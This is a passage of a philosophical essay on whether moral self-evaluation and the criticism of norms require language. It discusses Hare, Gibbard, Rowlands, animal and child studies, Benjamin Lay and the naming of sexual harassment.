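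Her judgement about risk does not commit her in this way. She can agree that silence would be perfectly safe for her colleague if their roles were reversed, and still insist that he speak up. If she calls his silence permissible, she can no longer insist that he speak up.

The test cannot force her to speak up. She might refuse to make any moral judgement and do what suits her, and Hare accepted that his argument does not work against such a person. She might also be a fanatic, who thinks that people too weak to defend themselves deserve blame and sincerely accepts that she would deserve it too in their position. Imagining herself in only one person's place can also excuse too much. If her colleague had lost the client, she would not want to be in his place when someone told the manager, but that hardly makes it wrong to tell. Hare's remedy was to consider everyone the judgement affects,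 including anyone else who might fall under suspicion.

He meant all this as an account of what words such as "ought" mean. Language is therefore part of his definition, but only because he identified moral judgements by studying the words people use to make them. This does not show that an agent needs those words to hold itself to the same verdict in both roles. The agent would need some language if Bermúdez were right that nobody can think "every" without it, but his argument for that is weak.

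### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard argues that an act is wrong, roughly, if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for other people to resent her. If she takes a foolish risk, it may make sense for her to feel afraid, or to be annoyed with herself afterwards, but others have no reason to resent her.

Gibbard adds that someone who says a feeling "makes sense" is expressing her acceptance of norms that permit it, rather than describing the feeling. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, treats this analysis as the central claim of Gibbard's book. The analysis depends heavily on what it is to accept a norm.

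For Gibbard, a person accepts a norm partly by being disposed to defend it in free discussion, where others press her to be consistent. She is merely *in the grip* of a norm if it governs what she does without this kind of support. For example, people keep a certain distance in conversation and step back when a stranger comes too close, though few have ever discussed the right distance. Jonathan Birch explains in an abstract in Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016) that Gibbard thought acceptance was uniquely human and depended on language, but that animals such as dogs could be in the grip of a norm.

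Gibbard's main illustration comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another man a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know this. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 men continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts, though many trembled, sweated and protested.

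Most people, when asked calmly beforehand, say that sparing a man agony matters far more than politeness or helping with an experiment. Gibbard suggests that Milgram's volunteers accepted this too, but were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation. This differs from ordinary weakness of will, in which a person gives in to an appetite, such as by eating a third slice of cake. Milgram's volunteers did something they hated because it seemed expected of them. According to *Reading Gibbard, Chap 4* (2010), a set of reading notes, Gibbard begins with conflicts between an "animal control system" and a "normative control system", and then turns to conflicts with social motivations. The employee could be in a similar position to the volunteers if she knows she should speak up but finds it unthinkable to contradict her manager in a meeting.

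Later research has made the illustration less clear. In *Obedience without orders*, Gibson reports recent work suggesting that Milgram's volunteers were not following orders. When someone hesitated, the experimenter used a series of prods, from "please continue" to a final "you have no other choice, you must go on". In Jerry Burger's partial repetition, published in 2009, nobody who heard the final prod went on. Some volunteers may have continued because they were persuaded that the research was worthwhile. If so, they accepted the norm they acted on, at least for that hour, and Gibbard's description does not fit them.

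Accepting a norm, in Gibbard's sense, requires language partly by definition. If accepting a norm includes being ready to argue for it, then no dog accepts one, but we learn nothing about dogs from that conclusion. Gibbard also proposes an empirical hypothesis, which could turn out to be false, that humans evolved a separate system of motivation because talking about absent situations helped them coordinate and plan.

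The hypothesis is hard to assess for two reasons. First, people can uphold norms without arguing for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* lists disapproving body language, ostracism and violence as forms of enforcement alongside explicit criticism. Second, language and norms have probably shaped each other. Lamm, in *Forever united*, points out that people learn and use language in a setting that already has norms, while their norms change because they can talk. So even a close historical connection between language and norms would not show that language produced the ability to accept a norm.

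Birch suggests in his abstract that being in the grip of a norm can mean anything from having a bare tendency to guiding action in sophisticated ways, all beneath conscious experience. If so, an agent might be able to do much more with a norm than a dog can and still be unable to defend it.

### Acting on another's distress without reflecting

Eleanor, the dying matriarch of an elephant family, could no longer stand. Grace, a younger elephant from another family, lifted her to her feet and gently pushed her to get her walking. Eleanor fell again. Grace shrieked, tried again to lift her, and stayed with her for an hour as night fell. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, a summary of his book *Can Animals Be Moral?*, Rowlands (2012) argues that nothing in the idea of a moral motive rules out Grace having one. He takes no position on what did move her.

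Philosophers usually distinguish *moral patients*, whose interests others should take into account, from *moral agents*, who are responsible for what they do and so open to praise and blame. Rowlands adds the *moral subject*, who is at least sometimes moved to act by moral considerations. Most adults are all three, but Rowlands thinks some animals may be patients and subjects but not agents.

A person can have a motive without being responsible for it. Rowlands imagines that his wife has hypnotised him so that he longs to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". His desire to mop is genuine, but he deserves no praise for the clean floor.

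To explain how an animal's motive could be moral, Rowlands looks at how emotions can go wrong. Suppose the colleague resents the manager for suspecting him. His resentment is mistaken if the manager never suspected him, and misplaced if the manager did suspect him but was entitled to. So his resentment is appropriate only if it is true that the manager wronged him, whether or not he ever has that thought. Rowlands calls an emotion *morally laden* if it depends in this way on the truth of a moral claim. He thinks an animal could have such emotions without being able to consider the claim.

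Followers of Kant object that a feeling which simply pushes an animal into action makes no moral demand on it. They hold that someone ought to resist a bad motive only if he can, and that he can resist it only if he can step back and examine it.

Rowlands replies with two people named after characters in Dostoevsky and Conrad. Mishkin helps people because their suffering distresses him and their happiness delights him, but he is incapable of asking whether these are the right feelings to have. Marlow is good at asking such questions and usually answers them correctly, and he would approve of everything Mishkin feels and does. If Mishkin got things right by luck, one might deny that he acts for moral reasons, so Rowlands supposes that unconscious processes in him reliably produce the right feelings for good reasons. Marlow then differs from Mishkin only in being aware of the reasons. Rowlands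 thinks it would be unreasonable to say that only Marlow has moral motives.

Rowlands also doubts that Marlow's awareness gives him control. If motives control Mishkin, something may equally control Marlow's verdicts on his own motives. Had Marlow been a guard in the Stanford Prison Experiment, the situation might have changed his standards along with his behaviour. Rowlands calls the mistake of ignoring this the "miracle-of-the-meta", a phrase Wisnewski quotes in a review of *Can Animals be Moral?* (2014). Rowlands's argument resembles Watson's objection to Frankfurt, that a second-order desire is only one more desire in the conflict.

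This shows that reflection does not guarantee control, but it does not show that reflection gives none. An employee who knows that she stays quiet whenever honesty would hurt her can ask a friend to check her reasoning. The friend may also be wrong, but two fallible checks are usually better than none. In *Animal Morality*, Schrynemakers offers a different defense of the view that animals can be moral. On this account, animals can unconsciously select from their motives, so they have the control that morality requires, but they are not fully responsible because they are not aware of their reasons as reasons.

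Marlow, unlike Mishkin, can also explain himself to other people. Some philosophers, following Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars, hold that only those who take part in giving and asking for reasons have reasons at all. Rowlands finds this circular. The practice is meant to explain how content is possible, but it consists of actions, and what makes something a particular action is the intention behind it, which already has content. If he is right, he has answered one argument for tying moral reasons to speech, but not the more modest suggestion that people learn to judge their reasons by defending them to others.

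Rowlands is less opposed to reflection than he first seems. According to Wisnewski, he grants that people understand their motives in a way many animals do not, that this may make moral progress possible, and that moral subjects and moral agents may differ only in degree. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, also rejects a threshold for moral agency. Wisnewski thinks Rowlands still needs to explain more fully what makes an emotion right or wrong, if not the subject's own reflection.

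Even if Rowlands is right about everything, Mishkin is not a counterexample to the strong claim, because he pursues good goals for good reasons but never evaluates those goals.

### Monkeys that went hungry

In 1964, Jules Masserman, Stanley Wechkin and William Terris reported an experiment on whether monkeys would give up food to spare another monkey pain. They trained 15 rhesus monkeys to pull two chains for food, then changed the apparatus so that the chain that brought more food also gave an electric shock to another monkey in full view.

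Ten of the 15 monkeys came to prefer the other chain, although it brought only half as much food. Of the remaining five, one stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for twelve. The monkeys were more likely to go hungry if they had received shocks themselves, and if they knew the other monkey.

Rowlands cites the twelve-day fast in IAI's *Can animals be moral* as part of the growing evidence that some animals behave morally. There are at least three explanations for what the monkeys did:

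- They cared about the other monkey and wanted to spare it pain.
- They found its distress unpleasant to watch and wanted to spare themselves the sight.
- They were afraid. A monkey that has felt the shock may take another's screams as a sign that it is in danger too.

The effect of earlier shocks fits the third explanation well, but it also fits the first, because an animal that has felt a shock may better understand what the other is going through. The effect of familiarity is slight evidence for concern, though a cagemate's distress might also be more upsetting to watch.

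The first two explanations overlap, because anyone compassionate finds suffering unpleasant to see. To separate them, an experimenter would have to give the monkey a shutter that hid its companion without stopping the shocks. A monkey that closed the shutter and went on eating would have minded only the sight. The psychologist Daniel Batson applied this reasoning to people in the 1980s by giving some of them an easy way to leave instead of helping.

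Whatever the result with the shutter, we would learn which want had outweighed the monkey's hunger. The monkey could be entirely unselfish without having asked whether its hunger was a good enough reason to pull the chain.

### What de Waal and Korsgaard disagree about

The primatologist Frans de Waal argued against what he called *veneer theory*, the view that morality is a thin layer over a selfish nature. In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), he pointed to apes that console the losers of fights, return favours and intervene in other animals' quarrels. In *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology*, Nelson notes that de Waal described some animals as taking part in proto-moral practices.

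Christine Korsgaard, who gives reflection a central place in her account of endorsing or rejecting one's impulses, replied in the same book. She also rejects veneer theory, partly because she doubts that people or other animals are as single-mindedly selfish as it assumes. But she denies that morality starts with kindness. In a passage Rowlands quotes, she says the essence of morality lies in the ability to judge what one ought to do and act on that judgement, "not in altruism or the pursuit of the greater good". She thinks this ability is probably unique to humans.

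De Waal responded by dividing morality into three levels. The first consists of sentiments such as empathy and a tendency to reciprocate. The second is the social pressure a group uses to keep its members in line. The third is judgement and reasoning, including people's judgements of their own motives. He thought other primates share much of the first level and some of the second, but he found little sign of the third outside our species.

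De Waal largely agrees with Korsgaard about what apes cannot do, but they disagree about the third level. He thinks it grew out of the other two and still depends on them. She thinks it changes the nature of action altogether, so that even a kind act is different when the agent could have asked whether to do it. Part of this disagreement is a factual question about evolution, but a fossil or an experiment would not settle which levels deserve to be called morality.

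### From joint commitments to self-judgement

Neither of them explains in detail how an animal that helps others could become one that judges itself. The psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes an answer in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016). Some hundreds of thousands of years ago, he thinks, early humans came to depend on finding food together, and this changed how they saw themselves:

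1. Two partners make a *joint commitment* to a shared goal, such as catching an antelope.
2. Each role has standards. Whoever drives the animal must not wander off, and whoever holds the spear must be ready.
3. The partners could exchange roles, so they see that the standards apply equally to both.
4. If one lets the other down, the other protests and expects him to recognise the protest as fair.
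5. Each then learns to make the same protest against himself. Tomasello interprets guilt in this way, as a judgement a person makes of himself on behalf of the partnership.

Later, as people formed larger groups with distinct cultures, they extended such standards from particular partners to everyone in the group. The employee needs these broader standards if she has never worked with her colleague.

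The third step is close to Hare's test, but Hare derived the reversal of roles from the meaning of "ought", whereas Tomasello derives it from people actually taking turns. The standard is also more than another want, as the third premise of the argument for language requires. If a hunter loses interest in antelope, his partner still has a claim on him.

Not every standard leads to self-judgement. Birch proposes that human norms began with skills such as toolmaking. In response, Tomasello remarks in *Norms require not just technical skill* that a chimpanzee that strips the leaves off a stick to fish for termites has a standard for the finished tool before it starts. Being able to find fault with the stick does not show that the chimpanzee can judge itself.

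Children provide some evidence for the idea of joint commitment. In 2009 Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues lured three- and four-year-olds away from a game with an adult. Children who had explicitly agreed to play together were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by saying something or handing over the toy, than children whose game the adult had joined without an agreement. This suggests that they felt they owed the adult something, though they may only have learned that it is polite to let someone know you are leaving.

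In that experiment the adult used words to propose the game. Tomasello believes that early humans could commit themselves with a look, a pointing finger or a mime, long before they had a conventional language. If so, an agent without public language could judge itself by a shared standard, and the strong claim would be false. But nobody can observe whether early humans felt guilty. It would be better to study living people like Chelsea, who cooperated with her family by pointing and miming before anyone taught her a language.

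### Moral agency at 18 months

Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, argues that children become basic moral agents at about 18 months, when they are only starting to speak. He defines a *basic moral agent* as someone who has desires about what goes on in other people's minds, such as a child who wants her brother to stop being sad. Nailer builds on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that people deserve praise or blame for acting from good or ill will, even if they do not control or endorse their motives.

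Nailer infers the age at which moral agency begins in these children from two other abilities, without any direct measurement of moral agency. At around 18 months, children begin to pretend and to recognise themselves in mirrors. The psychologist Josef Perner takes this as a sign that they can represent situations other than the one they perceive, and Nailer argues that desires about other minds require only this capacity. His conclusion is tentative, and he describes the evidence about these ages as contested.

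His *flexible moral agent* also has beliefs about whether an action is desirable, and uses moral reasons to guide what she does, justify herself and become a better person. Nailer thinks this stage begins no earlier than about three and a half years, when children begin to pass tests of false belief and get better at holding back impulses. In experiments, children of roughly this age also object when others break a rule. Nailer thinks only humans reach this stage, while a few other species may reach the basic one.

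A toddler who wants her brother to cheer up does not need to judge that desire, so the evaluation of goals belongs to the later stage, when children have been talking for two years. Nailer mentions that delayed language can delay the abilities he relies on, which fits the claim that children need language to acquire them. But children change in many other ways between 18 months and three and a half years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that language is responsible.

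### Facts and words

These writers could agree on the facts about the monkey that fasted for twelve days and still describe it differently, without any of them being wrong about it. Suppose researchers establish that it wanted its companion's pain to stop and would have fasted even behind a shutter, but that it never asked whether its hunger was a reason to pull the chain. Rowlands would say that it had a moral motive, and de Waal would see one of the building blocks of morality. Korsgaard would say that it was kind but did not govern itself, and Gibbard would add that it accepted no norm.

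The remaining disagreement is about the word "moral", but it may still affect who can deserve blame. Nailer thinks that even a basic moral agent can, while Rowlands thinks a mere moral subject never does. In the IAI interview *Animal Morality*, Rowlands recalls that medieval courts tried and executed animals, and assumes, like most people today, that this was silly. The two may not differ much in practice, since Nailer means blame as an attitude rather than a punishment.

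The word can also apply in part. *animal kindness* (2012), a blog post about the same group's work with monkeys, asks whether we can use our moral language "at full stretch" for animals. We probably can't. "Kind" fits the monkey well enough, but "hypocritical" doesn't, because a hypocrite has to profess a standard.

Part of the dispute is factual. The philosopher Tom Sorell doubts that animals behave morally, and Rowlands accused him of demanding that they think about their actions in moral terms. In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, Sorell replied that he requires only that they act for certain kinds of reason. Rowlands accepted this requirement in the same exchange, so they disagree about whether any animal meets it. A reviewer of *Can Animals Be Moral?* thinks the answer will come from interpreting existing evidence, not from collecting more. That is true of whether the word "moral" applies, but the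 shutter experiment would tell us something about monkeys that nobody knows yet.

The strong claim can also be read as a matter of definition or of fact. If a moral evaluation is by definition one that the agent is ready to defend in discussion, no agent without some means of discussion can make one. The factual question is whether such an agent could hold itself to a standard that goes against what it wants, and apply the same standard when the roles are reversed. One could look for this in a deaf adult who was never taught a language. If he protests when others take more than their share, he may only want more for himself. If he also refuses a larger share when nobody is watching, and puts back what he has taken by mistake, his behaviour is harder to explain without supposing that he has judged one of his own wants to be wrong.

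## How norms are learned from others and whether they can be criticised

People learn most of their norms from others, and by about the age of three they are already enforcing them. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught young children a made-up game. An adult used a bat to push a block across a board until it fell into a gutter, and called this "daxing". She also tipped the board to make the block slide into the gutter, but acted as if this were a mistake. Then a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, and tipped the board.

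Three-year-olds often corrected Max when his move was a mistake, in words such as "It does not go like this!" They rarely objected to the same move if the adult had presented both methods as equally good and had not named either. Two-year-olds also objected more when the move was a mistake, but they tended to give Max orders such as "Take the stick!" without mentioning how the game should go.

Another of their experiments shows more clearly what the word contributed. Every child learned a game called daxing, in which one block served as a die that showed when a player could put a block through a hole. Max then ignored the game and built something with the blocks, having said beforehand either that he would dax too or that he would rather build. The three-year-olds protested much more when he had said he would dax. They objected because he had said he was playing a game and then did not follow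 its rules, not because building was wrong, since they had just been building themselves.

Children can also infer a norm when nobody mentions one. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), an adult took junk out of a rubbish bag, laughed at it, and did something odd with it once. In one task, she used a hooked branch to pull a piece of bark towards her. A puppet later pulled the bark with the same branch, but held the branch differently.

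Each three-year-old saw four such actions and so had four chances to object. On average, they objected 0.94 times if the adult had shown them the action, 0.81 times if they had only watched a stranger do it, and 0.19 times if the stranger seemed to do it by accident. The adult never suggested that there was a right way to do it. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that children readily turn a single deliberate act into a rule for everyone.

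The children did not object to most of the puppet's actions, though some may have been too shy to do so. They also had some help from language, because the adult said "Oops!" when she acted by accident, which is a cue not to copy the action.

*Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler explanation of the protests. Children may dislike seeing a familiar action done differently, and they may have learned that "No!" and "must" are "pushy words" that change what others do. If so, a child who protests is trying to get the familiar action back and isn't judging anyone by a rule. The daxing experiment is somewhat harder to explain this way, because Max did the same thing with the blocks whatever he had said. But the children may have been surprised that he said one thing and did another.

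Some understanding of norms seems to come before speech. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen when an infant is surprised. The infants showed surprise when others disapproved of someone who behaved like everyone else, and when others approved of someone who behaved differently. They evidently expected conformity to bring approval, but they could expect this without having any view on whether conformity deserves it.

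Children probably don't need words to learn that there is a norm. Words help them name it and hold people to it. If three-year-olds really do conclude that everyone must do something because they saw one adult happen to do it, it is harder to explain how they could ever come to criticise the adults.

### Wrong even if the teacher allows it

Children do not treat all norms alike. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking them about different kinds of misbehaviour, such as pushing another child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school. He asked whether each act was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong at another school or if the teacher allowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that most children distinguish these two kinds of misbehaviour by their fourth birthday. They usually say that the teacher can make it all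 right to wear pyjamas but not to push someone off a swing. When they explain why pushing is wrong, they tend to mention that it hurts.

Turiel thought that children could work out for themselves that pushing people is wrong. A child who sees someone get pushed connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself. She then imagines the same scene without the push, finds it better, and infers that people ought not to push each other. This would be a very early case of comparing outcomes and arriving at a standard.

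Even if it is better that nobody gets hurt, it does not follow that people *ought* not to hurt each other. A child needs something more to reach that conclusion, and Turiel does not explain where she gets it. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that she learns the rules from other people, and that strong feelings make some of them seem to apply no matter what anyone says. In one of his experiments, a man at a dinner party spits into his glass before drinking. People tended to say that this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, just as they did about hitting. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that 71 percent of participants thought the spitting negatively affected the other guests, so Nichols's participants may have been thinking about harm too.

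Turiel's finding matters for criticism because a child who thinks the teacher cannot make pushing right has a standard by which to judge the teacher. It is less clear that adults apply such standards consistently. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, point out that almost all the harmful acts used in this research were school playground examples, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They asked 1,635 adults online to judge more serious cases. Each participant judged one case in two versions, and in most cases an authority allowed the act in one version and prohibited it in the other.

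| Act | Said it was OK when allowed | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Participants' judgments also depended on how long ago an act took place. Many thought it had been acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago, when the practice was common, but not in 2004.

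Kelly and colleagues infer that many people let an authority decide whether a harmful act is wrong. But people may judge forbidden acts more harshly partly because they also disapprove of disobedience. A teacher who illegally spanks a pupil is breaking the law as well as hitting a child, so people can think her behaviour worse than legal spanking without thinking that the law settles whether spanking is wrong. In four of the six cases, most participants still condemned the act when an authority allowed it. Even so, permission clearly influences people's judgements about harm, especially where the practice has some respectable purpose, such as training soldiers.

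People may also learn from their group which acts no authority can permit. In two recent studies, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked about acts such as eating a pet dog that a car had killed. Many participants said such an act harmed nobody, yet judged it wrong whatever the authorities said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it is still undecided whether Turiel's account of morality holds across cultures.

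### Judging a group by what it taught

The employee's firm taught her that people look out for themselves. Her parents may have taught her to be fair, but they were passing on another group's norms. If other people supplied both her standards and the words for them, she seems to have no independent standard by which to criticise those people.

People have nevertheless criticised the norms of communities that taught them morality. In the 1730s many of the Quakers in Pennsylvania owned slaves. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados, had learned much of his morality from Quakerism. He denounced the slave owners so fiercely that the Quakers disowned him in 1738. In 1758 their yearly meeting in Philadelphia turned against members who bought or sold slaves. Philosophers have given at least four accounts of how such criticism is possible.

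One of them relies on the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. The sailors can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell applied the image to ethics. A person can question any part of her moral outlook, but she has to rely on the rest to do it. Lay could rely on the Quakers' belief that there is something of God in everyone, and on their rejection of violence, to attack slavery, which was plainly violent.

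Criticising a group's norms from within works only if some of the group's existing beliefs are sound. If the Quakers had also believed that God was absent from Africans, Lay would have had less to appeal to. McDowell can reply that everyone, including the critic, has to start from beliefs they already hold. That is hard to deny, but it means that people with a consistent enough set of bad beliefs might have no way to find out that they are wrong, although few groups are that consistent.

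Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar's *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012) gives inconsistency itself the main role. On their account, someone who judges two concrete cases differently, and is told that they are alike in every way that matters, has to change one of her judgements or find a relevant difference. Lay apparently understood this. According to an early biography, he once kept a neighbour's young son in his house while the parents searched for him. When they arrived in distress, Lay told them that the boy was safe, and that they could now imagine how the parents of the girl they held in slavery must feel.

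In Hare's test for moral judgements, people also reverse roles, but they must commit to a universal rule. Campbell and Kumar need only the two cases, and they think emotion and deliberate reasoning both contribute. Lay's neighbours felt that something was wrong with their position without having to state a principle.

Consistency doesn't determine which judgement people should change. They could make their judgements consistent by caring less about both children. Slaveholders were also very good at finding supposed differences between the cases, and a group teaches its members which differences count.

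According to Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as a participant in a free discussion. He thinks the discussion must really take place, because someone who only imagines other people's views will easily get them wrong. No enslaved person would have agreed to slavery under such conditions, and the employee's colleague would not agree to a rule that lets her use him as a scapegoat. This account gives language a larger role than the others do, because it makes discussion the test of a norm's validity, whereas Gibbard treats readiness to defend a norm in discussion as part of accepting it.

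However, the test is hard to carry out. Babies and animals can't take part, some people agree out of fear, and others can't put their objections into words. Habermas requires that nobody be excluded or put under pressure. Since no real discussion fully meets that condition, people still have to guess what those who were absent or afraid would have said.

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher suggests that a society can improve by solving its problems, without a picture of a perfect society. Medicine has advanced in much the same way, by dealing with one disease after another. To criticise her group's norms, a person then needs only to identify a problem that they cause or leave unsolved, and doesn't need a standard from outside the group. Kitcher thinks societies should look for such problems by taking complaints seriously and discussing them with everyone affected.

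But people disagree about what counts as a problem. For American slaveholders, escapes by enslaved people were a problem, and Congress tried to solve it with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Few people would now call that progress. Kitcher can exclude such cases by insisting that enslaved people help to decide what the problem is. His account then depends on discussion, as Habermas's does, and leaves out people who know that something is wrong but can't yet explain what.

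### Moral talk as joint problem solving

The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks that moral knowledge is mostly a skill. People learn to recognise cruelty or unfairness from many examples, as they learn to recognise faces, and the rules they state only roughly summarise this skill. If he is right, Lay did not need a principle to see that slavery was cruel.

Andy Clark replied in an essay of 2000, *Word and Action*, that even rough summaries are extremely useful when people work on a moral problem together. Suppose the employee asks a friend for advice, and the friend says, "You'd be making him your scapegoat." The friend is pointing out something they can both consider, not deducing anything from a rule, and the employee can answer by pointing out something else. This lets people who have learned from different examples combine what they know.

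Churchland accepted much of this in a reply published in the same volume. He agreed that talk and institutions extend and improve moral thinking, and that an account of the brain alone would miss something vital. But he maintained that moral thinking is originally done without words.

The remaining disagreement is about which contributes more. Clark's view is more helpful for understanding criticism. If every member of a group has learned to see its practices as normal, one member's skill may not be enough to detect what is wrong with them. By talking, the members can discover that they have all had the same experience, which none could have learned from her own case.

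### How "sexual harassment" got its name

In 1971 Carmita Wood became an administrative assistant in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University. Clanchy (2023) tells her story in detail in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*. The job brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor who would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers. She developed chronic pain from the stress, applied for a transfer without success, and left in 1974.

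When she claimed unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had quit. She did not know how to describe what had happened and said only that her reasons were personal. The state refused her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went to Lin Farley, a former colleague who belonged to a consciousness-raising group, in which women compared their experiences. They found that every woman in the group had been through something similar.

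They decided to hold a public meeting about it and needed a name for it to put on the advertisements. Susan Brownmiller's history of the women's movement records that they considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job". None of these seemed quite right, because they wanted a term that would also cover subtle but persistent behaviour. Then somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

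Before this, a woman could describe what a man had done, but other people could easily dismiss it as flirting, office humour or a private matter. Paulette Barnes, who worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency, claimed that her supervisor had abolished her job because she refused to sleep with him. In 1974 a judge dismissed her case, describing the dispute as one about "an inharmonious personal relationship". A year later a court in Arizona rejected a similar case, reasoning that the supervisor had only been satisfying "a personal urge". Wood had been denied the benefits because she used the same word, "personal".

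Elzinga (2018) describes how feminists developed the concept of sexual harassment in consciousness-raising groups and public meetings and then built it into the law. In 1977 an appeals court ruled in favour of Barnes. It reasoned that her supervisor would not have made the same sexual demand of a man, so he had imposed a condition on her job because of her sex. Employers already knew they could not base pay or promotion on sex. This is the kind of argument Campbell and Kumar describe, since it required the law to treat like cases alike. In 1986 the Supreme Court accepted that sexual harassment could be a form of sex discrimination even if the victim lost no money.

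The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood's case famous in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She calls it a *hermeneutical injustice*, which occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts unfairly prevents someone from making sense of an important experience, or from explaining it to others. Such a gap can also be mere bad luck, as when someone can't explain her condition because doctors have not yet identified the disease. Fricker thinks Wood suffered an injustice because women had little part in the professions that shape shared concepts, such as law, politics and journalism.

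Fricker also claims that Wood could not fully understand her own experience. Clanchy notes that several critics find this hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to take the experience to a feminist group. Wood had also tried for some time to get away from the professor. Her inability to make the official understand is much less controversial.

The word therefore seems to have expressed a judgement that the women had already made. They could not have rejected "sexual coercion" as a poor fit unless they had some idea of what they were trying to name. The group at Cornell had not yet found its term when Barnes brought her case, and Wood had needed no special term to object to what the professor did.

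But to turn her own objection into a criticism of the norm that women should put up with such behaviour or leave, she had to see that her experience was an instance of something general. She learned this when the other women told their stories. The term came last, and it let people who had not been in the room apply the same judgement to other cases. It also grouped acts that look trivial one at a time. A single brush against someone may be an accident, but "harassment" implies a pattern and somebody responsible for it.

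So the conversation probably did more than the word to make the criticism possible. This supports the view that people need language to criticise some norms, at least when nobody can see the whole pattern from her own position. But it does not support the strong claim, because Wood judged the professor's behaviour intolerable before anyone had a name for it.

Clanchy adds that Wood needed an explanation partly because of the rules on benefits. If the state had paid every citizen a sufficient basic income, she would not have had to make an official understand why she left. This would have spared her one injustice, but it would not have stopped the professor.

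### When the words hide the wrong

A group sometimes needs more than new words. Falbo (2022) argues in *Hermeneutical Injustice* that people can have the right concept and still fail to apply it because another concept interferes.

Her main example is Brock Turner, a student and competitive swimmer at Stanford University. A jury convicted him of sexually assaulting Chanel Miller while she lay unconscious. Many people imagine rapists as strangers or monsters, and they saw Turner as a popular, athletic and privileged "golden boy". His father wrote to the judge praising his inner strength. Everyone involved already had the concept needed to describe what Turner had done, but the familiar picture of a golden boy made the word "rapist" seem not to apply to him.

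The word "wife" is a clearer case, because the law gave it this effect. Until 1991 English law generally held that a man could not rape his wife, on the theory that she had permanently consented by marrying him. Falbo takes the example from the philosopher Katharine Jenkins, who argues that the law wronged women by making them wives on these terms. A woman could say that her husband had forced her, and any listener would have understood her, but calling her his wife already implied that he had committed no rape.

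These cases complicate every account of criticism that relies on discussion. Even when everyone speaks fluently and agrees on the facts, their shared vocabulary may lead them to the wrong conclusion. The employee's colleagues could mislead her in the same way by telling her that she is just being ambitious. Language supplies both these descriptions and the means to correct them, as when somebody insists that a husband can be a rapist. Correcting them depends on whether people can revise one of their concepts in light of another, and they may be slow to do so when the existing arrangement suits them.

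### Whether anything changed except the pressure

A sceptic might say that none of this is really criticism. After employers became liable for sexual harassment, men learned that they could lose their jobs for certain behaviour. Their conduct and language may have changed because the penalties changed, without anyone judging the old norm to be bad. On this view, people follow norms because of social pressure, and when the pressure shifts, they adopt different norms and call this progress.

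People can know what a norm requires without wanting to follow it. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* describes an experiment in which German children aged six to nine decided whether to share something. They were more likely to share when the experimenters told them to do as they thought they ought to than when told to do as they wished. Something similar may be true of many adults who avoid saying what they think about women at work.

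In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept that social conditions strongly influence morality. They think that people tend to be suspicious of outsiders when threatened by disease, scarcity or war, and can extend their concern more widely when life is safer. But they deny that this explains all moral change. In their view, people also have a capacity for *open-ended normativity*, which lets them reflect on their norms and revise them for reasons. Safe conditions make this capacity easier to use, but do not determine what people will conclude.

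Their best evidence is that people have extended moral concern to those who could neither pressure them nor do them favours, as in laws against cruelty to animals. Some reforms have also been very expensive for the reformers. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years.

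This is a good answer to the idea that moral change merely follows the interests of the powerful, but a weaker one to the idea that it follows pressure of some kind. People can lobby on behalf of animals, and British politicians faced petitions against the slave trade from hundreds of thousands of voters and non-voters. Most people who came to oppose the trade may have done so because their neighbours did.

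The sceptic has more trouble explaining the people who start such changes. When Lay denounced slavery, nearly all the pressure on him was to keep quiet, and the Quakers expelled him when he refused. He can't have been responding to a social pressure that did not exist until twenty years later. The sceptic might answer that Lay was under pressure from his religion, or from his memory of what he had seen in Barbados. But those were his reasons for thinking slavery was wrong. If "pressure" includes a person's reasons, the sceptic's claim gives no grounds to doubt that Lay was criticising his group.

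## Whether stated reasons change what people pursue

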